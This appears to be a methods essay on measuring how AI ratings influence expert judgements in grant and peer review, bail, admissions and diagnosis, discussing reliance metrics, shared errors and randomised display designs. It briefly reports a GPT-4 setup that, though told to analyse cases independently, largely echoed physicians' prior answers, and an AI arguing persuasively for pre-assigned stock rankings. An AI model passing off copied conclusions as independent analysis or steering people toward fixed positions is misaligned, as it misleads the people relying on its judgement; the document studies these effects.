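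An expert's first rating may already reflect the AI's influence, even if she gives it before seeing the AI's rating. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with help from an AI system, which in one condition had been trained on data with too many dengue cases. They observed that repeated use of the AI could affect the diagnoses people gave before seeing its advice on a new case. Similarly, an expert who has learned over fifty proposals that the AI gives small laboratories lower ratings may start doing the same. The weight of advice would miss this influence because it counts only how she changes her rating after seeing the AI's.

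### Weights for AI and human advice

Even without these faults, the weight depends on how the analyst averages it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, ran a forecasting game with 69 participants as part of a university course. The participants played city managers and predicted quantities such as the number of applications a municipal grant programme would receive. They made a forecast, saw a recommendation and forecast again. A label attributed the recommendation to an enterprise AI (the city's own decision-support system), a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but Liu and Sinchaisri had set all the numbers in advance.

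| Label on the advice | Pooled weight (95% interval) | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42–0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36–0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37–0.71) | 0.44 |

The enterprise AI had the most influence by the pooled measure but the least by the average measure, which ranked the human expert highest. The pooled weight is the single number that best fits all the revisions together, so rounds with a large gap between the first forecast and the advice count more. If a person ignores advice 10 units away and moves 60 units towards advice 100 units away, her two weights are 0 and 0.6. Their average is 0.3, but the pooled weight is 0.59. The average measure also left out rounds in which the advice was within five units of the first forecast, and it counted negative weights as 0 and weights above 1 as 1.

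Neither column shows that people prefer one kind of adviser, because the intervals overlap widely and each label appeared on different tasks, in the same order for everyone. No group revised its forecasts without advice, so an unknown part of every weight may come from changes participants would have made anyway. When participants saw both AI recommendations at once, the pooled weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for their own first forecast.

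The pension experiment likewise produced several estimates of influence. Among the 81% of participants who revised their portfolios, the average weight of advice was 0.51. Counting everyone else as zero lowers it to 0.41, and the comparison between the randomised groups gave 0.37. The weight of advice divides each person's movement by their own distance from the recommendation, whereas the comparison between groups divides by the fixed distance between the two recommendations. Only the comparison between groups removes drift that both groups share.

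### Agreement and reliance

For yes-or-no judgements, researchers usually speak of reliance on the AI instead of a weight. Final agreement with the machine is a poor measure of reliance, since some experts would have agreed anyway. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define it as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human one:

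reliance = P(final decision = AI recommendation | AI recommendation ≠ human recommendation)

In a before-and-after study, the human recommendation is the expert's own first judgement. Suppose two experts each judge 100 proposals as fundable or not, and neither changes a judgement that matches the machine's.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement matches the machine's | 80 | 40 |
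| First judgement differs | 20 | 60 |
| Switches to the machine's recommendation | 5 | 45 |
| Final agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Reliance | 25% | 75% |

The final agreement is identical, but Expert B is three times as likely to give way in a conflict.

The definition leaves out every case in which the first judgement already matches the advice. As von Felten and colleagues explain, reliance can't be inferred in these cases, because the person gives the same answer whether she relied on the AI or kept to her own view. In a before-and-after study, the expert described earlier, who was right unaided but easily swayed by the AI's rating, enters an 8, sees that the AI also gave an 8, and keeps her rating. To find out how readily she would have followed the AI, researchers have to show her a different number, which means measuring the value effect.

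People may also treat agreement cases differently from conflicts. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 trials in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of self-confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. If experts tend to be more confident about proposals where they already agree with the AI, their reliance in conflicts will overstate how easily a different AI rating would have changed their ratings of those proposals.

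Guo and colleagues also separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Many researchers call reliance appropriate if people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, but this definition can lead to contradictory diagnoses. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet researchers then find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

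Suppose an expert and a machine disagree in 20 cases, and the machine is right in 12 of them and the expert in the other 8. Someone who could always tell which of them was right would get all 20 correct, while someone who always followed the machine would get 12. The expert follows the machine 8 times, 6 of them correctly, and gets 12 cases right overall. If she had chosen her 8 occasions perfectly, she would have got 16 right. So of her 8 wrong decisions, 4 come from following the machine too rarely (reliance loss) and 4 from following it on the wrong occasions (discrimination loss). Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of the possible gain over the better of the machine and the human alone, which here is 8 decisions, so each loss is 0.5. If we knew only that she followed the machine in 40% of cases, we could tell only that she followed it less often than the ideal 60%. Whether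 relying on a machine makes verdicts more accurate is also a separate question from whether it changes them.

### What experts report

Asking experts whether the machine influenced them would take much less work. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI-26 did this after giving each of the 22,977 papers in the main track's full review one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human reviews. In 13.8% of the survey responses, programme committee members and chairs agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and in 55.6% they disagreed.

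The 13.8% can't serve as an estimate of influence. The survey was voluntary and drew 1,434 responses about AI reviews from a committee of more than 28,000 people, so those who answered may have been unusually enthusiastic or annoyed. The question also combined evaluation with interpretation. A reviewer could understand a proof differently after reading the AI review and still give the paper the same score. Every paper had an AI review, so there was no group without one to check the answers against.

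The AI reviews deliberately contained no scores or recommendations. Any influence they had came from their comments, so nobody can calculate a weight of advice or a value effect in points from this pilot. An AI system that shows a score of 8 beside the reviewer's empty score box might have a very different effect.

Any such question is hard to answer correctly because the reviewer has to know the rating she would have given without the AI. If she read the AI review before making up her mind, she never formed that rating and can only guess at it. She may not notice that an objection came from the AI, or she may credit the AI with a change she would have made on a second reading anyway.

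Experiments that measure influence directly suggest that people often misjudge what influenced them. Wang and colleagues recorded shoppers' opinions before and after each source of information, and asked them to rank the sources by helpfulness. The shoppers consistently ranked customers' reviews above AI summaries, even though the AI summaries sometimes influenced their opinions more. Helpfulness is not quite the same as influence, since a person can be swayed by something she found unhelpful. But in a series of experiments with 1,401 people, described in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) also report that participants were often unaware of the AI's influence.

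Self-reports can still be useful, but some questions work better than others. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and rank them again. For half of the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values. Tailoring raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and moved rankings towards the AI's. Participants who received tailored arguments also reported more influence. They did not rate the AI as detectably more correct, intelligent or trustworthy, so a researcher who used trust as a proxy for influence would have missed the effect.

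Unlike the conference reviewers, these investors could see whether they had moved, because they had recorded a ranking before the conversation and the screen displayed it beside the AI's. Even then, a decision may partly shape the answers people give afterwards. In the pension experiment, 27% of participants said afterwards that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%. Participants who wrongly believed this moved less towards the AI's recommendation. Choi and colleagues caution that some of them may have rejected the advice first and decided later that their own portfolio was better.

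## What existing records can reveal

Experiments are slow and need the funder's cooperation. Before planning one, an analyst can check five things in the files the funder already has:

1. Could the expert have seen the machine rating before giving her own?
2. Did the developers train the model on these experts' ratings?
3. Do blind ratings exist for the same items, or for similar ones?
4. Do the machine and the expert make the same mistakes?
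5. Do they give the same reasons?

Checking which score came first can save further analysis. If an expert submitted her score before anyone ran the AI system, the AI score cannot have influenced hers, however closely the two agree.

### Who saw what, and when

The analyst needs three timestamps for each proposal: when the system produced its score, when the screen displayed it, and when the expert first entered a rating. The time of final submission is not enough, because an expert may enter a 6, look at the AI's 8 and change her score. If the software keeps only the latest version of each rating, the records won't show the original 6.

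A rule against using AI does not guarantee that experts rated without it. At the machine learning conference ICML 2026, some reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use language models. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers used watermarked PDFs to catch those who used them anyway. The organisers flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result. The true share of reviews that broke the rule is probably higher, since a watermark works only if the reviewer gives the marked file to a model.

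The analyst should also check whether the machine had access to the expert's rating. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which some physicians wrote down their own diagnoses and then pasted them, with the case, into a customised version of GPT-4. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) summarises a later analysis of 58 cases, in which the model listed all of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. Much of the agreement therefore came from the expert's influence on the machine (E → M), and an analyst who considered only M → E would have got the direction wrong.

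### Past ratings in the training data

The developers of a custom system can say whether they trained it on the funder's earlier scores. Outsiders rarely see the training data of a general-purpose language model, but the analyst can at least check whether the ratings were public before the model's training ended. Everett and colleagues avoided memorised answers by using unpublished patient cases.

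Testing a model on unpublished cases does not rule out the influence of habits it picked up from other text. Amoei and colleagues warn that a model trained on medical writing may absorb the same rules of thumb that mislead clinicians. Comparing agreement on ratings from before and after the end of training has a similar limitation. A sharp fall in agreement on the newer ratings would suggest memorisation, but steady agreement would not rule out influence, because a prejudice learned in training, such as one against small laboratories, can also affect how the model rates newer work.

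### Finding blind ratings

Blind ratings show how much experts agree with the AI when they haven't seen its scores. A funder may have blind ratings from rounds before it bought the AI system, from programmes that never displayed the scores, or from days when a software fault hid them. It can run the current system on those old proposals and compare the new AI scores with the old expert scores.

Amoei and colleagues propose collecting such ratings deliberately before a hospital adopts an AI tool. Each clinician records a diagnosis without help, a fixed version of the model receives the same information, and evaluators mark both answers against an agreed standard. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the results are:

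| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), or about 7 cases. Both are actually wrong in 15, although neither had seen the other's answer. Hard cases alone can produce this pattern. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson on 27 independently written versions of a computer program. In a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than if their failures had been unrelated.

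### Why shared mistakes are more telling

Two competent raters will often give the same correct answer simply because it is correct. When they give the same wrong answer, there must be another explanation, such as copying, a shared cue or an ambiguous proposal.

This kind of analysis needs items with a known answer, which overall quality scores lack. Suppose, then, that the funder's experts and its AI system also assign each proposal to one of several ethics categories, and that a legal office later establishes the right one. Blind experts repeat 15% of the machine's errors, while experts who saw its answer repeat 40%. If exposed experts copy the machine at a rate c and otherwise judge as blind experts do, then

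0.40 = c + (1 − c) × 0.15

c = (0.40 − 0.15)/0.85 ≈ 0.29

Out of 100 machine errors, experts who see the machine's ratings copy about 29 and independently make about 11 of the other 71. They would have made about four of the copied errors anyway, so seeing the ratings adds only 25 repeated errors.

Matches on correct answers are much weaker evidence of copying. If blind experts match 80% of the machine's correct answers, the same copying rate raises this only to 86%, because agreement is already high. Copying therefore makes a match only 1.07 times as likely when the machine is correct, compared with 2.7 times when it is wrong.

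The formula also applies to Everett and colleagues' trial, where the model may copy the physician rather than the reverse. If a complete match with the physician's list counts as a copy, the model's copying rate is (0.48 − 0.03)/0.97, or about 0.46. The 3% is a good baseline because both groups of physicians worked on the same set of cases.

Without blind ratings, an analyst might use the overlap that unrelated errors would produce as the baseline. This is how error consistency works, a measure that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced to compare people with image-recognition systems. It records only whether each rater was right or wrong on each item:

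error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap)/(1 − expected overlap)

Overlap here is the share of items on which both raters are right or both are wrong. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove that this measure equals the copying rate if the two raters are equally accurate and one copies the other on some items and answers independently on the rest.

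But the proof assumes that copying is the only thing the raters have in common. In the invented hospital example, the overlap is 86% and the expected overlap is 84.4%, so error consistency is about 0.1. The clinician never consulted the model, yet reading this value as a copying rate would imply that she copied about a tenth of her answers from it. A baseline from experts who rated blind avoids this mistake because it already includes the effect of hard items.

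Even with a good baseline, c is an approximation. Experts may reject the machine's absurd errors but accept its plausible answers, and would then copy correct answers more often than c implies. Seeing any machine answer might also make them read less carefully and make more errors of their own.

Errors are also scarce. Even if each group of experts saw 100 machine errors, the 95% confidence interval for c would run from about 0.17 to 0.42. If the machine is wrong a tenth of the time, the funder would need 1,000 ratings from each group to collect that many errors. Klein and colleagues find that intervals for error consistency are still about 0.2 wide with 400 items.

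For quality scores, an analyst can use the average rating from several experts who did not see the AI's rating as a stand-in for the truth. The analyst can then check whether the AI and an expert who did see its rating deviate from that average in the same direction. This is weaker evidence, because both may have spotted a real flaw that the other experts missed, and the analyst would wrongly count that as a shared mistake.

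### A baseline from comparable items

A shared cue can lead both raters to the same mistake without any contact between them. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday events. In one, roughly, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The better answer is "colder", because the soup is not on the stove, but both people and models often got it wrong. Both were also more accurate about whether someone was north of a city than about whether someone was north of a painting, though the logic is the same. A second group of people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same problem again, which indicates that people were not just guessing.

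The blind baseline therefore has to come from items that are misleading in the same ways. Suppose the funder takes its 15% baseline from an old round, before applicants began polishing their proposals with chatbots, and that polish now misleads both raters about the ethics category. If blind experts would repeat 30% of the machine's errors on today's proposals, c is only 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14, and if they would repeat 40%, there is no sign of copying.

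Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite 60 conference papers without adding any research, and AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale. The rewriting added many hedging and emphatic words. Human reviewers did not score the rewritten versions, so it is unclear whether this polish is a shared cue or moves only M. The funder could find out by giving the original and rewritten versions of some proposals to different blind experts.

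It should also compare items of similar difficulty, in case it displays AI scores mainly for complex proposals.

### Identical wrong answers

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. In a yes/no task, two raters who are both wrong must give the same answer, so the match adds nothing to the fact that both were wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that error consistency ignores whether wrong answers match even when there are more options, so two raters who are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score. Their measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and it reduces to error consistency when there are only two options.

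Examiners looking for copying can use the same reasoning. Suppose two students miss the same ten questions, each with one correct and four incorrect options. If they worked independently and the wrong options were equally tempting, the chance that they chose the same wrong option every time would be (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. On a true/false exam, their wrong answers would always match because each question has only one wrong option.

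The one-in-a-million figure no longer holds if some wrong options are more tempting than others. If a common misconception makes students match on 60% of the questions they both miss, the probability of ten matches is 0.6¹⁰, or about one in 165. In a large examination, some honest pairs would probably match on all ten. The examiner therefore needs a blind baseline, which is how often students in different rooms, who could not have copied from each other, choose the same wrong option.

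Language models often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An examiner would suspect copying, and the two models may share an undisclosed origin.

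Other tests also show models giving the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 ten-option questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. All 37 gave the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 of the 37 did on six others.

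Kim and colleagues found that models make more similar errors when they come from the same company or have the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies, and Goel and colleagues report the same trend. So if enough of the funder's supposedly blind experts privately consult chatbots, even ones from other companies, their repeat rate might rise from 15% to 25%. The formula would then give a copying rate of 0.20 instead of 0.29, and the funder would underestimate the influence of its display.

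### Agreement between people and machines without exposure

Evidence on whether people and machines share mistakes is mixed. Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition systems erred on the same pictures as one another more consistently than people did. But the overlap in errors between systems and people was close to chance on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with language models on 2,133 medical cases. According to Amoei and colleagues, the models' errors resembled one another's more than they resembled the physicians'. *The PERFORM Study*, which compared language models with medical residents on cases in obstetrics and gynaecology, reports a correlation of 0.67 between their error patterns.

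The amount of overlap evidently depends on the task and the models. In Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday problems, the strongest models were more accurate than people, and their answers resembled people's less. So a funder can't use a baseline from another field, or one measured before a major model update.

Experts who have not seen an AI's ratings can agree with the AI as closely as with each other. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts assessed 24 cancer research papers without seeing any AI output. The researchers then added each model's answers to the experts' to see whether agreement within the group fell. For two of the four models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano, agreement was statistically indistinguishable from agreement among the experts alone.

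In a study closer to grant review, Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference, and compared the models' scores with the conference reviewers' scores.

| Pair of reviewers | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|
| AI and human | 0.15 |
| The two AI models | 0.49 |
| Two humans, same 60 papers | 0.14 |
| Two humans, all ICLR papers | 0.18 |

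Human reviewers agreed with one another no better than the AI models agreed with them, so the 0.15 doesn't show that the models judged papers badly. The models' higher agreement with one another, 0.49, suggests that they share something beyond what they share with people. All of these figures except the one for the whole conference are imprecise because they come from only 60 papers.

The reviewers had not seen these AI reviews, which the researchers generated for the study, but their scores may still reflect AI use. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models, and a detection tool classified 21% of the conference's 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues do not report removing such reviews from the "human" scores for the 60 papers. They seem to have kept them, because the sample has 238 human scores, about four per paper, and ICLR papers received an average of 3.9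 reviews, including AI-generated ones.

AI-written reviews could account for much of the agreement. Suppose AI models produced 21% of the 238 scores, and those scores correlated at 0.49 with the test models' scores. If the AI and human scores had similar averages and spreads, the AI-written reviews would contribute about 0.10 of the overall correlation of 0.15, leaving little agreement between the test models and human reviewers. The real contribution may be smaller, since a reviewer can choose a score herself and ask a chatbot only to write the text.

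### Same verdict, different reasons

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, compared the reasons behind matching scores. Fifty people with experience of AI, recruited online, and an AI judge (Claude Opus 4.5) rated how well AI models had behaved in 50 conversations and ticked the good and bad behaviours they had observed on a prepared list. The human and AI scores correlated at 0.84. Petrova and Burden measured the overlap in ticked behaviours with F1, which is 1 when two selections are identical and 0 when they share nothing. F1 was 0.69 for good behaviours and 0.11 for bad ones. They conclude that the judge and the human raters often reached similar verdicts while citing different reasons.

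They also suggest less interesting explanations, including flaws in the form that participants filled in and ambiguous descriptions of the behaviours. People may disagree with one another about reasons just as much. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of human annotators marked errors in the same texts. The F1 between the groups was 0.11 to 0.20 when a match required both an overlapping passage and the same type of error. Marking passages freely leaves more room for disagreement than ticking items on a list, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show why a comparison of reasons needs a human baseline too.

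When an expert and an AI give the same score for different reasons, the strength of this as evidence that the expert judged independently depends on what she saw. If the screen showed the AI's comments along with its score, and her review mentions none of them, she probably did not copy its argument. If it showed only a score, such as an 8, her different reasons are weak evidence, because she could have accepted the 8 and then looked for merits to justify it.

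Matching reasons are ambiguous in the same way as matching scores, since two reviewers may independently notice that a sample is tiny. A shared false reason is much stronger evidence of influence. If the AI comments that a proposal has no control group, and the expert makes the same claim although the proposal describes one on page 12, she has probably relied on the comment. The funder can count such errors among exposed and blind experts and calculate a copying rate as before.

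Wording can also reveal copying. Baumann and colleagues found the phrase "how does the method handle" in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the 60 papers. The most common phrases in the actual ICLR reviews each appeared in less than 1% of them. A stock phrase like this suggests that a model wrote the text, but it does not identify the model or show who chose the score.

The reasons given for a rating may not be what produced it. A reviewer can form an impression from polished prose and then cite the sample size, and a language model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its score. Recording an expert's reasons before she sees the AI's score and comments helps with part of the problem, because they cannot have given her the idea for a weakness she has already listed. They may still change how many points she takes off for it.

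## Randomising the machine rating that experts see

When a coin toss decides what appears on an expert's screen, the toss is unrelated to quality and to every other hidden cause of her rating. The analyst can therefore detect influence without measuring quality.

The displayed score can still follow quality, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the funder has two AI systems that rate a proposal M₁ and M₂, and a coin decides which rating to show:

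displayed score = (M₁ + M₂)/2 + T × (M₁ − M₂)/2

T is +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The first term rises with quality because both systems' scores track it, so a plain regression of expert ratings on displayed scores is still biased. Only the second term depends on the coin. The analyst therefore has to compare proposals where the coin selected the higher score for display with proposals where it selected the lower one.

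A funder can use chance in four main ways:

| What chance decides | Effect the analyst can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to show or hide the rating | Presence effect | No expert sees a different rating for the same item |
| Which of two defensible models' ratings to show | Value effect, where the models disagree | Disagreements may be few or small |
| Which of several random draws from one model to show | Value effect, where the draws differ | Draws may differ very little |
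| Whether to show a deliberately wrong rating | Value effect, for any item and any size of error | Hard to justify when real decisions are at stake |

### Showing or hiding the rating

The Dane County bail trial, described by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, used the simplest design. A court clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff ran the algorithm on all of them. The judge received a printout with the risk scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them for even-numbered cases, and no printout for odd-numbered ones. Prosecutors could not steer a case into one group, because only the clerk knew which number came next.

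On average the printout did almost nothing. The judge released 74.4% of arrestees on a signature with it and 74.8% without it. But the average hides two opposite movements, which appear when the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published are split by recommendation:

| Share of arrestees given cash bail | Printout hidden | Printout shown | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% | +8.3 |
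| Algorithm recommended release on a signature | 14.9% | 11.4% | −3.4 |

When the judge had not seen the algorithm's recommendation, he or she imposed cash bail 28 percentage points more often in cases where the algorithm recommended it than in cases where it did not. When the judge had a printout of the recommendation, the gap was 40 points. The printout therefore added about 12 points, with a standard error of about 4. An analyst who had only the cases with a printout might attribute all 40 points to the algorithm.

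Those 12 points are not quite a value effect, because no arrestee's case came with the opposite recommendation. The analyst has to assume that the judge would have responded to a given recommendation in much the same way in both kinds of case. The printout also contained facts about the arrestee's record, and some of the effect may come from those facts rather than from the algorithm's recommendation. To measure the influence of a score alone, a funder should give both groups of experts the same background material.

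The judge's decisions moved towards the algorithm but did not become detectably more accurate. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists also did no better on average when they received AI predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of what they already knew. An analyst who measured only performance could mistake either result for a lack of influence.

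### Two models and 19,545 applications

Estimating a value effect requires showing experts different ratings for comparable items. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, with real admissions decisions at an unnamed, highly selective American university. In the 2022 cycle, admissions officers read each of 19,545 applications alongside an algorithmic score from 1 to 10. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests and wanted a rough signal to help officers decide which applications to read early or look at again. No one was admitted or rejected automatically on the basis of the score.

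Lee and colleagues built two models that predicted an applicant's probability of admission from grades, essays, activities and other parts of the application. The models differed only in their training data, which was the previous year's decisions for Model 1 and the previous two years' decisions for Model 2. Each model sorted applicants into ten equal groups, and an applicant's group was the score. For each application, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

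The models were about equally accurate overall, but their scores differed for 14,305 applicants (73.2%), by an average of about two steps on the ten-step scale. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.75.

| Which model gave the higher score | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 |
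| Model 2 | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 |
| Both combined | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.42 |

The combined effect of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions depended little on which of the two scores they saw.

The data are consistent with more influence than that wording suggests. The 95% confidence interval is 0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33, or about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of 1.1 points would mean that the higher score raised an applicant's chances from about 40 in 1,000 to 51 in 1,000, a relative increase of about a quarter. The central estimate is a relative increase of about a tenth. The experiment rules out the possibility that officers simply followed the score, but it can't rule out an effect large enough to matter to a rejected applicant.

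If officers did follow the score, the effect should grow with the gap between the two models. Lee and colleagues report effects for each size of gap, but where Model 1 gave the higher score, the signs are the reverse of what the admission rates printed beside them imply. Recalculating from those rates and combining both directions gives:

| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Effect of showing the higher score (points) | Standard error |
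|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +2.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1,156 | +0.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 462 | −4.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 164 | +1.2 | 2.1 |

The effect rises up to a gap of three but not consistently beyond it. The large negative figure for a gap of five is based on about a dozen admissions, so it is not very reliable. The positive figure for a gap of three is based on about 60 and is harder to dismiss, though one of six rows could stand out by chance. Lee and colleagues are right that there is no steady trend, but the corrected rows look a little less like pure noise than the printed ones.

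They also looked at applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, where influence would matter most, and report an average effect of −0.5 percentage points. The printed admission rates instead imply about +0.5, with a standard error of about 1. About 9% of this group got in, so a relative increase of about a quarter is possible here too.

### Why admission rates rose with the score

Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, whichever model produced it. Lee and colleagues infer from this that the scores were "consequential inputs" to the officers' decisions, but their own experiment shows why that doesn't follow.

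The models' only task was to predict whom this university would admit. If they did it well, admission rates would rise with the score even if officers never looked at it. The models did predict well on applications from the previous year, when officers could not have seen the scores because the models did not yet exist. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant at random, each model gave the admitted one the higher predicted probability about 87% of the time. The route from past expert ratings to the machine rating would therefore produce the rise without any influence.

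In the Dane County trial, Imai and colleagues likewise found that higher risk scores went with harsher decisions whether or not the judge had seen the scores.

Randomisation helps only if the analyst uses it. The rise in admission rates does not use it, because it compares applicants with high scores to applicants with low ones. The estimate of 0.42 points compares applicants who had the same two scores available and differed only in which one was randomly chosen for display. This design also improves on the hidden second system described earlier, which required the two systems to be equally related to quality. Here each model's score was displayed for about half the applicants and hidden for the rest, so any difference between the models affects both sides of the comparison equally.

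Without the "consequential inputs" claim, a small effect has two possible explanations, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell apart. Officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have relied on it but treated a 6 and an 8 as nearly the same. If they did the latter, a gap of five or six steps could still have influenced them. The experiment also can't show a presence effect, because every application came with a score. If seeing scores led officers to spend less time on the lower-scoring half of applications, applicants with two low scores would have suffered whichever of the two was shown.

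### Several draws from the same model

A funder with only one AI system may not need a second. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can score a proposal 7 on one run and 9 on the next. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, show how to treat each such random variation as an experiment on one person. Their examples concern how features of content, such as an AI-written loan pitch or a rental listing in search results, affect the people who see it. Applying the method to expert ratings extends their idea to a use they did not test.

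The funder would run the model twice on each proposal, show the expert one score and log the other. Two independent runs are equally likely to come out in either order, so it is a matter of chance whether the expert sees the higher score or the lower one. The effect is then

average expert rating when shown > unshown − average expert rating when shown < unshown

The unshown score can't affect the expert. It is useful because it reveals what else she might have seen, and so which proposals are comparable. Suppose the model's two runs give 7 and 9 for strong proposals and 3 and 5 for weak ones:

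| Proposal | Shown | Unshown | Expert rating without influence | Expert rating with influence of 0.5 per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Strong | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Weak | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Weak | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |

Regressing expert ratings on the shown score gives a slope of 0.8 without influence and 0.9 with it, which barely distinguishes the two cases. Comparing ratings under the higher and lower draws distinguishes them clearly. Without influence, experts average 6 whichever draw they see. With influence, they average 6.5 when they see the higher draw and 5.5 when they see the lower one. The draws are two points apart, so this one-point difference gives an estimated influence of 0.5 per point, which is correct.

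The analyst has to leave out proposals that get the same score twice, since the expert would have seen the same number either way. If 60% of proposals were tied and the analyst counted each as a zero effect, the estimate would shrink to 40% of its true size. Comparing proposals tied at 8 with proposals tied at 4 would be worse, because it would bring back the difference in quality that randomising removes.

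When the software was more likely to show one score than the other, for instance because it usually displays its first choice and only occasionally the runner-up, the analyst needs their relative probability so that she can give more weight to the unlikely displays. She can estimate this probability by rerunning the model if nobody logged it. If the question is whether a score of 6 or more influences experts, each expert rating needs a weight proportional to 1/P, where P is the probability of the result the expert saw (6 or more, or below 6). Athey and colleagues advise rerunning the model until that result has come up a fixed number of times, such as five, and dividing the total number of runs by that number. On average this gives exactly 1/P, whereas inverting the observed frequency from a fixed number of runs gives weights that are too large.

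This works for old records only if the funder can still run the same model version with the same prompt and randomness setting. Athey and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing the reruns with the scores originally displayed. Among proposals that score 6 or more in 30% of reruns, about 30% should also have had a displayed score of 6 or more. If 50% did, something about the system has changed.

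The estimate applies only to proposals that the model rates differently from run to run, and experts may also be unsure about these proposals and more easily swayed. The estimate also includes the effect of anything else shown to experts that varies between runs. If the screen shows written comments, a 9 will usually come with more favourable comments than a 7, and the analyst will measure the effect of both together. Showing only the number avoids this.

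### Deliberately wrong ratings

Two models, or two runs of one model, may never differ by five points on an obviously strong proposal. Researchers have to make up the rating to find out how an expert would respond to a difference that large.

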